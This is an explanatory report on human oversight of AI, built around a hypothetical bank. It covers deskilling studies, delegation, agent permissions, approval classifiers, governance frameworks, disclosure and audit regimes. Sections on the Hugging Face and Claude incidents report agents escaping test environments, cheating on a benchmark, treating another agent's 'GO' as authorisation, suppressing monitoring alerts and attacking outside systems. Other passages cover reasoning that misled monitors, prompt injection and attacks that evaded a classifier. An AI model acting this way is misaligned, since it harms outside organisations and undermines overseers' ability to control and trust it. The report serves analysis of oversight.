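The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. According to *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, trials have consistently found that doctors who use the software detect more adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The extra growths they find are mostly very small, and it is unclear whether finding them saves lives.

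In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres did without AI, before and after the centres introduced it. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months afterwards.

A fall of six percentage points is large, but the study did not randomly assign doctors or patients. The patients examined without AI in the later period may have differed from the earlier ones, or something else may have changed at the centres. Budzyń and colleagues concluded only that continuous exposure to AI "might reduce" detection, as HMP Global Learning Network reports.

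A Norwegian trial has since found no such effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

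| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors did significantly better while they had the AI. After the AI was removed, neither group's results differed significantly from those at the start. Six of the 13 doctors ended up with lower detection rates, five with higher ones and two with about the same.

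The Norwegian result weakens the case for lasting skill loss but does not refute the Polish result. Pedersen and colleagues measured performance once doctors no longer had the AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it for other patients. Doctors may pay less attention while they are used to having help, then recover once it stops. The Norwegian trial was also too small to rule out a substantial decline. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland.

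Other studies are also reassuring but have weaknesses. Okumura and colleagues found that doctors' unassisted detection rates did not decline after AI arrived, and an editorial on their study is titled *Long-term learning and not deskilling*. However, Pedersen and colleagues note that the study lasted three years, long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI performed better in later colonoscopies than those who trained conventionally, but it compared only six doctors. The evidence on colonoscopy is therefore more mixed than suggested by the subtitle of Lenharo's article, which states that reliance on AI "degrades the abilities" of physicians.

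Even if AI erodes a skill, the loss may not matter. The surgeon Nabil Chehade once worried that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. But the technology improved until surgeons could deal with many complications without open surgery, he recalls in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026). Sharma and colleagues make a similar point about people who use satellite navigation and can no longer steer by the stars. In their view, losing a skill disempowers someone only if she needs it to see her situation accurately, judge it by her own values or act on those values.

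By that test, a loan officer can safely forget how to calculate interest by hand, but not how to tell a sound application from a bad one, because the bank relies on her to catch the system's mistakes, hear appeals and take over when it fails.

If officers keep up their skills by deciding some applications without the system, the bank can also use those decisions to compare their accuracy from year to year. It would need about 900 decisions in each year to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 85% to 80%. That is feasible for a whole department but not for one officer, and if a manager judged an officer's skill from thirty test files, the result would mostly reflect chance.

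### When is delegation a free choice?

People often choose to hand over decisions, and doing so can be a way of exercising agency. A customer who tells her bank to move €100 into savings every payday gives up deciding each time so that she can keep to her plan to save. An assistant that refuses to make a decision a user has asked it to make may restrict her choices while trying to protect them.

This objection applies directly to *HumanAgencyBench*, which deducts points when a model makes an important decision that the user has explicitly asked it to make. Sturgeon and colleagues reply that people should not rely on current models for consequential decisions after one short exchange, and that the user would no longer be the source of her own action. The first reason is reasonable but will weaken as models improve. The second is less convincing, because the user chose to delegate.

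Sharma and colleagues treat deference as harmful only when it leads someone to hold false beliefs, adopt values that are not her own, or act in ways she would reject. They acknowledge that high ratings for potentially disempowering conversations could reflect "a robust human desire to defer".

People who delegate a decision usually keep control of it if they understand what they are handing over and can take it back. The customer with the savings instruction chose the goal herself, knows what the bank will do and can cancel in a minute. Another customer starts by asking the assistant about one bill, and a year later she asks it about every purchase. She never decided to hand over her budget, and she no longer knows enough about her finances to manage without help. She may well have saved more money than the first customer, but she could not easily overrule the assistant if its advice got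 worse.

People don't always need to be able to reverse a decision. A customer with a gambling problem might ask her bank to block payments to casinos and to make the block hard to lift. She gives up some control later because she knows she would probably use it to gamble. The bank respects her agency by keeping the block in place, provided she understood it and asked for it herself.

The bank could look for the difference by asking a sample of customers, three months after they give the assistant a task, what it now does for them and whether they would set it up the same way again. It could also record how many people who try to cancel succeed, and how long cancelling takes.

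The argument from free choice is weaker for workers, because if the bank requires its officers to use the loan system, it has delegated part of their judgement whether or not they agree. The argument does not apply to applicants at all. An applicant whom the bank refuses on the system's advice never chose to delegate anything, so the bank cannot answer her complaint by pointing out that many people are happy to let AI decide.

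## What changes when an AI agent does the work?

The hypothetical bank's loan system makes a recommendation, and an officer decides what to do with it. An AI agent plans the steps towards a goal, carries them out itself using software tools, looks at the results and continues until it finishes or needs help. Its mistakes can affect customers before anyone has seen them, so the bank has to arrange much of its oversight before the agent starts.

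### How an agent works

Suppose the bank has an agent prepare loan applications. One applicant's payslip is four months old. The agent asks her for a newer one, reads it, corrects the income in her file, runs the loan system again and drafts a letter for the officer. Nobody scripted these steps, and if the new payslip came from a different employer, the agent might also ask for her contract.

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) divides an agent into four parts:

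- The model plans the work and chooses each action.
- The harness is the set of instructions and limits the model works under. The bank's might require approval for every letter.
- The tools are the services the model can use, such as email or the loan system.
- The environment is where the agent runs, including the files, websites and systems it can reach from there.

Each part can include a safeguard, but a weakness in one can undo the others. For example, a loan applicant might upload a file containing a hidden instruction to approve her loan, a trick called prompt injection. A well-trained model will usually ignore the instruction, but not always. If the bank hasn't given the agent a tool for approving loans, the agent can't approve hers even if the model follows the instruction.

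### Why approving every step fails

The bank could make an officer approve each action. It receives 40,000 applications a year, or about 160 per working day. If the agent takes 30 actions on each, officers would get 4,800 requests a day. Even at ten seconds per request, which is too short to check a payslip, approving them would take more than 13 hours of officers' time each day.

People also stop reading the requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue". Users of Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers, approve 97% of its requests to take an action, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because most of the requests are probably harmless.

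The same article describes an experiment that provides better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects, but the decline within sessions is consistent with fatigue.

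Even an attentive officer learns little from checking steps one at a time. "Change income to €2,900" looks routine unless she knows that the agent has mistaken a yearly bonus for monthly pay. Errors also accumulate. If the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and errors are independent, its chance of getting all 30 steps right is 0.99^30, or about 74%, so about a quarter of the applications would contain at least one mistake.

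### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic set out five principles for agents in August 2025, in Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents*:

- People keep control of how an agent pursues their goals, particularly before high-stakes decisions.
- People can see what the agent is doing and why.
- The agent acts in line with human values and with what its users expect.
- The agent protects privacy over long periods of work. For example, it should not reveal one department's confidential plans while helping another.
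- The agent resists attempts to trick or misuse it.

The company is describing its own product here, so the framework is better evidence of its intentions than of its results.

The first principle has changed most in practice. In 2025, Claude Code could read files without asking but needed approval to change anything, though users could give lasting permission for routine tasks. By April 2026, users of Anthropic's main apps could choose whether to always allow each kind of action, require approval for it or block it. With such settings, the bank could let its agent read applicants' files freely, make it ask before sending a letter, and stop it from moving money.

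Permissions of this kind work well for short tasks. For longer ones, Anthropic added "Plan Mode" to Claude Code. The agent presents its whole plan, which the user can edit before approving, and the user can still step in later. Users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of requests for single actions. They evidently give plans more thought, although we can't tell from these figures whether they reject the bad ones.

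An officer also approves a plan before the agent has discovered anything. The plan may be to confirm an applicant's salary with her employer, and the agent may then find that the employer has closed. The bank should require the agent to get approval again before departing from the plan. Supervision is even harder when an agent hands parts of a task to other agents working in parallel. Anthropic says it is still exploring how users can follow and steer that work.

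Anthropic also trains Claude to ask for help by putting it in ambiguous situations and rewarding it for pausing instead of guessing. In the company's study of how people use its agents, Claude checked in with users roughly twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupted it only slightly more often.

Anthropic presents this as a sign that the training works, but it compared easy tasks with hard ones, not models with and without the training. The comparison also doesn't show whether Claude asked about the right things. For example, an agent that misreads a payslip with complete confidence will not ask about it. Users may have interrupted rarely because little went wrong, or because they could not tell that something had.

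The study also found that people supervise differently as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code act without individual approval in about 20% of sessions, The Decoder reports. Experienced users do so more often, but they also interrupt the agent somewhat more. They seem to approve fewer actions in advance and instead step in when something looks wrong, which works only if they notice the problem in time.

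### When software approves the actions

In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default in Claude Code for most individual and team subscriptions. Most approvals now come from a classifier, a program that sorts actions into safe and risky. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions again. In October the company announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps.

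A year after publishing a framework in which people approved changes, Anthropic had handed most of the approving to software. It justified this by saying that many users had already stopped reviewing changes themselves. About half of active users had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of sessions began with permission checks switched off.

The classifier blocked 937 of the dangerous commands in the experiment (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers stopped only six that it had missed, so using both would have raised the total to 943.

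These figures are catch rates, and a buyer also needs to know how often the classifier blocks safe commands. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous. If both kinds of error were equally harmful, a classifier with an 89% catch rate would have to block fewer than about 0.09% of safe commands to do more good than harm. Most uses can tolerate a higher rate, because a wrongly blocked command may waste a minute, while a dangerous one may destroy a database. But a bank would soon switch the check off if its agent stopped at every third payslip.

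Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences between users or their tasks may explain part of the gap.

Outside companies also tested the defences at Anthropic's request. Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models it tested in auto mode. Repeats of one scenario are not independent, and counting only the 72 scenarios puts the highest plausible success rate at about 4% by the rule of three. If all 720 attempts were independent, the limit would be about 0.4%. Apollo Research, a safety company, used attacks built to defeat the classifier, which missed 12% of them at first and 7% after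 Anthropic strengthened it.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The bank could likewise let software check the agent's routine requests for documents and have an officer review refusals and payments.

### Guidance from Singapore

Singapore's government published a governance framework for AI agents in January 2026 and updated it in May. The country's digital ministry described it as the first comprehensive guide of its kind for businesses (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). The framework holds people accountable for what their agents do. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) describes four parts, beginning with assessing and limiting the risks, and says the update added case studies on topics such as automation bias and agents supplied by other companies.

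The framework advises organisations to decide in advance where a person must approve an action. The triggers are high-stakes decisions, actions nobody can undo, unusual behaviour by the agent, and limits the user has set. At the bank, a person would need to approve sending a refusal, because the decision is high-stakes, and permanently deleting an applicant's documents, because nobody could undo it. Related Singaporean guidance recommends running emergency stops on separate infrastructure that the agent cannot alter.

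In May 2026, researchers, companies and government bodies at an international meeting in Singapore agreed on ten principles for managing agents. Under the principle on human oversight, people should make decisions at set points in a long task, because nobody can approve every action. The choice of points depends on how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. Developers build in a way for an agent to pause and ask, and deployers choose which kinds of oversight their work needs. Where agents pass work to one another, whoever runs the system that coordinates them has to keep the oversight coherent.

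Under this principle, an organisation can relax its approval rules once an agent has proved reliable. Anthropic used a lower standard for auto mode, testing whether it was at least as safe as an average user clicking through approval requests. That comparison is sensible for a company replacing those clicks, but a check that is safer than inattentive users can still be too weak for a bank's payments, so the bank would need to set its own limit on harm.

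*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) divides the path to greater autonomy into four stages. An agent first advises, then shares the work with people, then does limited tasks under review, and finally acts within rules that the organisation can audit. At every stage, the organisation records what the agent did and who approved it. Some rules are fixed, while another AI model interprets those that need judgement. The stages resemble Utah's staged release of prescribing systems, but the paper sets no thresholds for moving between them. It illustrates the idea with an email agent but does not test it.

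### Continuous assurance

An organisation that loosens its approval rules needs current evidence that the agent is reliable. An annual audit is poor evidence if the agent's model, tools and instructions change every month. In *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026) argue that assurance should work more like modern cybersecurity, where software constantly checks whether protections are working.

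Their method begins with a claim that the organisation has to support, for instance because a law requires it. The organisation links the claim to a risk, a control that reduces the risk, and evidence that the control works. Suppose the bank claims that its agent never sends a refusal without an officer's approval. A program could check every night that each refusal letter sent has a recorded approval. If even one didn't, the claim would fail, and the failure would appear in the status of the agent and of the whole bank.

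Lupo and colleagues compared 13 existing frameworks, including NIST's and the EU expert group's checklist, and found them too dependent on documents and occasional reviews. Their own framework did well in the comparison, but they had also designed the comparison. They also showed how to apply the framework to Microsoft's Copilot assistant, which shows that the method is workable but not that it prevents harm.

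A continuous check covers only the problems that somebody thought to look for. For example, the nightly program would pass a letter that an officer had approved without reading. The bank would still need people to examine a sample of the letters and look for what the program was missing.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of several models when agents escaped their isolated environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised channel, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). Some of them also gained control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

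The agents were mainly trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the test's 898 tasks were ones no OpenAI model had ever solved, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. Many agents already had an answer that OpenAI would have accepted, but they kept going because they had misjudged how the test was scored.

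In one episode, an agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as authorisation. Some agents refused to take part, but the environment did not require the others to get a person's permission. An agent at the bank would need a reliable way to tell an officer's approval from a message that only looks like one.

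### The four Claude incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during tests. PBS reported that two of the organisations told Anthropic they had not noticed the intrusions. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search of about 141,000 records had missed. A later search of about 481 million records found no other case as severe.

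The same outside partner had built all four tests. Its instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left access open. The models then behaved differently, as Anthropic described in a detailed assessment:

- Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not, and continued.
- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission to attack it.
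- An internal research model decided that it was in a copy of the internet. It stopped when it realised its mistake.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task. Anthropic has studied this case less closely.

Even the third case is only partly reassuring, because the internal model usually continued the attack when researchers re-ran it from earlier points in the record.

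The table compares the failures in the two companies' incidents.

| Layer | OpenAI and Hugging Face | The four Claude incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Unknown weaknesses let the agents out | A configuration mistake left internet access open |
| Instructions and limits | OpenAI did not apply the protections it uses for customers | The instructions did not state which systems the model could target |
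| Monitoring | The monitors that read agents' reasoning were not running on these tests | Anthropic mostly reviewed samples afterwards |
| Model | Agents cheated, persisted with tasks they could not solve and took orders from one another | Models misread evidence or acted recklessly to finish the task |
| People | A team saw warning signs in May, but leaders who responded to a related fault in July did not know their significance | Nobody had made sure that the environment was sealed |

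In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that it had been relying largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the environment. Proper isolation would have prevented the Claude incidents, but a model that behaves well only when isolated is a poor choice for an agent with access to customers' files. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 test, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

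Instructions and limits can greatly change how an agent behaves. OpenAI later found that running its models with the instructions and harness it uses for ChatGPT could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure in this test more than a hundredfold. Customers normally get these protections, but both companies had reduced their safeguards to measure what the models could do. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often a bank's agent would misbehave in ordinary work.

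### Can people oversee an agent by reading its reasoning?

Many models write out their reasoning as they work, and people or software can check it for signs of trouble. OpenAI concluded that its current monitoring of this reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever it trains or tests its more capable models with tools.

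However, a model's written reasoning does not prove why it acted. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude appeared to have attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated. The evidence was that Claude had repeatedly written this. In September, the company said it should not have made such a strong claim on that basis.

Researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from several points in the record, adding clearer signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but largely behaved as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the history of the task were much more likely to recognise that the systems were real.

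The model's reasoning could also mislead monitoring software. When Anthropic tested new monitors on the old records, one that read the reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to classify the harm as not real. Monitors designed to block dangerous actions as they happened caught the behaviour reliably. The bank should therefore have at least one check that compares the agent's actions with its permissions, whatever reasons the agent gives.

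Developers can also make reasoning less informative by accident. If they reward a model for how its reasoning looks, it may learn to hide what it is doing. Anthropic tries to keep reasoning from affecting rewards but found that it had done so by mistake in a fraction of its training runs. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, because they increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows.

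### The legal response

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public and calls it a "public nuisance" under state law. The complaint also cites OpenAI's own report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. A separate emergency stop should withstand this kind of interference.

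OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. That may be a fair objection to unequal treatment, but it also weakens any claim that the danger was unforeseeable. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) adds that, according to the state, about 700 agents carried out the attacks. The state also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, but had disclosed only 27 cases. The state wants $2,500 from each of two defendants for every proven violation, so the total depends on how the court counts violations. Court orders to change how OpenAI tests its models, or to give up profits, could matter more than these penalties.

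In October, Euronews reported on the European Commission's response to the incidents at both companies (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). The rules at issue are the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which are separate from the high-risk duties that will cover the bank. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests.

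The Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic in early December. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), formal investigations could open that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. If the research exemption does apply, the Act would protect people better from an agent on the market than from the same agent in a laboratory, even though the organisations that the agents entered had not agreed to be exposed to either.

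### What people still have to decide

The bank's directors have to choose which tasks an agent may do, which tools and files it needs for them, and which actions need an officer's approval. For example, an agent that prepares applications does not need to see the accounts of customers who have not applied. The directors are responsible for these choices, even though software can apply them thousands of times a day.

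The head of lending then writes the limits as instructions. Anthropic now advises its testing partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the second becomes false if someone misconfigures the system. At the bank, "Do not contact applicants' employers" is safer than "You cannot contact applicants' employers". The agent also needs an acceptable way to fail. If the bank scores it only on completed files, the scoring rewards it for guessing the income of an applicant whose employer has closed.

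Someone must have the authority to stop the agent and to decide when it can restart. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A rule like this makes stopping the default, so the person on duty does not have to prove that something is wrong, but she must still judge whether the alert is false. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes wrongly dismissed warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, so those tasks stayed in use for too long. The bank could have a second person check a sample of dismissed alerts.

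Stopping an agent does not undo what it has done. If it has sent letters quoting the wrong income to 50 applicants, an officer has to find those applicants, correct their files and decide which applications to reconsider.

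## What must be disclosed, and can outsiders check it?

If the invented bank's AI agent sends 50 applicants letters quoting the wrong income, people outside the bank will probably learn of it only if the bank tells them or an applicant complains. Even then, they must rely on the bank to say whether it sent 50 letters or 500. So someone who doesn't benefit from making the bank look good needs to check what it discloses.

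### Four audiences

People need information for different decisions, so one document rarely serves everyone.

| Audience | What they have to decide | What they need at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Whether to rely on a particular recommendation | The system's known weaknesses, its uncertainty in this case, and whom to tell about a fault |
| Deployers | Whether to buy a system, and for which cases | Results for customers like their own, the conditions of the tests, past incidents and notice of updates |
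| Regulators | Whether the organisation is obeying the law | Full test records, incident logs and confidential technical details |
| The public | Whether to accept this use of AI, and whether the rules are strict enough | The system's purpose, the bank's safety policy, serious incidents and the results of outside checks |

Affected people belong to the public, but they also need notice and reasons that concern their own case.

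A loan officer with three minutes per application needs a one-line warning on her screen that the system performs poorly for self-employed applicants. She has no time to look for it on page 90 of a technical report. A regulator needs the full report, because a one-line warning may not show how poorly the system performs. The bank can also give regulators trade secrets and security details that it has good reason not to publish.

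Publishing a policy lets anyone compare an organisation's promises with its later conduct and dispute changes to the policy. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes one such dispute, over the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Nathan Calvin objected that the company had abandoned commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

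Under EU rules, information about high-risk systems goes mostly to deployers, regulators and affected people. Rules for developers of the most powerful models focus more on informing the public. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposes requiring the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, certify that they are following them, and publish test results for each model. Lying about compliance would be illegal. California enacted similar duties later that year in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.

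A ban on false statements helps when outsiders cannot check a claim, because it gives employees who know the truth something specific to report. It helps less with honest mistakes, such as when a developer overestimates its own safeguards.

### Model cards and system cards

A model card is a short document about a trained model. The 2019 paper *Model Cards for Model Reporting* proposed the format, and *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (Kennedy-Mayo and Gord, 2024) describes its nine categories. The developer states what the model is and what it is for, names the factors that could affect its performance, and explains which measures and data they used to evaluate it. The developer also describes the training data, gives detailed results, discusses "ethical considerations" such as possible harms, and adds warnings and advice.

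In a card for the bank's loan system, the developer would state under "intended use" that the system is for personal loans and not for mortgages. Under "factors", the developer would list the groups and conditions that might affect performance, such as whether an applicant is self-employed, and under "quantitative analyses" would give the results for each. The bank needs these separate results most, and a card with only an overall accuracy figure would leave them out.

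Kennedy-Mayo and Gord want to replace "ethical considerations" in model cards with two categories, one for the characteristics of trustworthy AI and one for risks and their management. A bank could then compare a card with its own policy line by line. They also report a concern that model cards suit practitioners and regulators better than the people affected by a model's output. A refused applicant, for example, would learn little from a table of error rates.

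A system card covers a model together with its safeguards. Developers of general-purpose models often publish one at release, and the leading companies' cards can be very long. The cards typically report how the model did on standard tests, whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, how well its safeguards withstood attack, and whether it showed signs of deceiving people. Anthropic also publishes separate risk reports, in which it argues from such evidence that the remaining risk is low. The August 2026 report has 186 pages, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an outside reader's guide to the report.

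Even a long disclosure may contain results that outsiders cannot use. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined what 13 developers disclose, including what they publish about testing. Most reported many tests, but often with too little detail for anyone else to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. If the questions were in a model's training data, a high score may only reflect memorised answers.

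The developers were most secretive about their training data, the computing power they used, how people use the models after release, and the effects of that use. A system card also describes a model only as it was at release. If the bank builds a customer assistant on a general-purpose model, the card probably won't show how often the model misstates the cost of a loan, so the bank has to test that itself.

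### How open are the developers?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores the companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others use to build products. Researchers at Stanford and other universities have produced three editions, the latest in December 2025.

The researchers score companies on 100 indicators, giving one point for each piece of information a company discloses adequately. The indicators cover the resources that go into a model, the model itself, and its distribution and use. In 2025 they asked 23 companies to submit reports on their own practices, and scored 13. For six of those, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, they gathered the information themselves, using an AI agent to help search. They also let companies respond and improve their disclosures.

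| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

Scores varied widely. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Those two companies shared nothing about their training data, their models' risks or what they do to reduce those risks, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a low ranking but have little to gain from a high one.

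The drop from 58 to 41 overstates how much more secretive companies became. In 2025 the researchers changed the indicators for the first time and made several harder to satisfy. They also added four companies, which scored 14, 14, 26 and 32. The other nine averaged about 49.

Some of the decline is real, though. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% the year before. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37. Even AI21 Labs, one of the three highest scorers, stopped disclosing the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions involved in training its models.

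Companies that sell mainly to other businesses were much more open than those that also sell to consumers. Business customers may ask more questions before they sign. If so, a bank's purchasing department can do more for transparency than a bank customer can. But only four companies sold mainly to businesses, and they may differ from the rest in other ways.

The index measures whether a company discloses information, not whether it behaves well. A developer that fully described a careless safety process could score higher than one that kept a careful process private.

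### Self-assessment

An organisation's check on itself is the weakest kind. It is cheap, and insiders know where to look, but they also choose the questions and have reasons to want certain answers. The EU expert group's checklist and the declaration that a loan system's developer signs under the AI Act are both checks of this kind.

An honest self-assessment can still miss things. Anthropic relied on AI agents in its first search for cases in which Claude had entered outside systems during tests, and the search missed the transcripts containing the fourth case. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff noticed those transcripts in August while assembling material for METR, an outside evaluator, before METR had read anything.

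The bank can get some of this benefit from its own audit department if the auditors do not report to the head of lending. A customer still cannot tell a thorough internal audit from a lax one.

### Certification to ISO/IEC 42001

Certification involves an outside body. For ISO/IEC 42001, auditors usually first read the organisation's documents and then check whether staff follow them. A certificate normally lasts three years, with shorter visits in between.

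The standard covers a management system, not a product. Auditors would check the bank's routines, but not whether the loan system wrongly refuses fewer than 5% of sound self-employed applicants. If a developer advertises its loan software as "ISO 42001 certified", a buyer could easily believe someone had tested it.

Buyers should also read the certificate's scope. A company can certify one division and leave out another, so the certificate on a bank's website might cover only its fraud department. The company also chooses and pays its certifier, which gives the certifier some reason to be lenient, although accreditation bodies supervise certifiers.

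Certification still helps the bank rule out some poor suppliers. A supplier with no inventory of its systems and nobody in charge of incidents would struggle to get a certificate, and it would be a poor choice however accurate its software was.

### New York City's law on hiring software

A law can require an organisation to undergo an audit and publish the result. New York City's Local Law 144 does this for software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. It was one of the first laws anywhere to require an independent audit of algorithms for bias, according to Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*.

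In New York City, employers must commission an audit of their hiring software every year, post a summary on their website and give candidates at least ten business days' notice before using it. N'dure explains in *NYC Local Law 144* that the city has enforced the law since 5 July 2023, with penalties that start at $500.

The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each sex and each racial or ethnic group by dividing the group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. If the software selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.40 / 0.50, or 0.8. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose software scored 0.5 could post the result and still comply, though it might be breaking discrimination law. The audit also doesn't test whether the software picks people who are good at the job.

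*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024) found that few employers posted audit reports or notices telling candidates about the software. Student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, and found 18 reports and 13 notices.

The law covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own software fits that description. Any of the 373 employers with no posted audit may be breaking the law, may use no such software, or may have decided that its recruiters use enough of their own judgement for the law not to apply. Outsiders cannot tell which, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

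The city's enforcement agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, had much the same difficulty. In December 2025 the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review of its work. State auditors examined 32 companies and found 17 potential violations that the agency had missed, while the agency had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective".

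The auditors criticised how the agency handled complaints and how little it investigated on its own initiative. A newsletter from the comptroller, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that the agency had particular trouble when employers disclosed nothing. Candidates who don't know that software screened them can't complain about it, so the employers who hid the most were the least likely to be investigated. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency has agreed to adopt most of the recommendations.

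Better enforcement would help, but the law's design also lets employers stay silent with too little risk. The city could require every large employer to declare each year whether it uses hiring software, and to give reasons if it considers the software exempt. Failing to file the declaration would then be a violation that inspectors could see.

### Evaluators with inside access

Advanced AI models are hard to audit from outside because much of the relevant evidence is in companies' internal records. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates advanced models, has been negotiating access. In early 2026 it ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally. The companies had no right to approve the resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), but they could redact confidential material and could withdraw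 without METR announcing it. Because withdrawals can go unannounced, a company's absence from such a report is hard to interpret.

METR has also reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had based this argument partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no" in its summary.

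METR agreed with the conclusion anyway, because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It added that it would probably have disagreed based on the original report alone. A reader who knew only that an outside evaluator agreed with Anthropic would have missed most of what METR found.

### METR's October 2026 review

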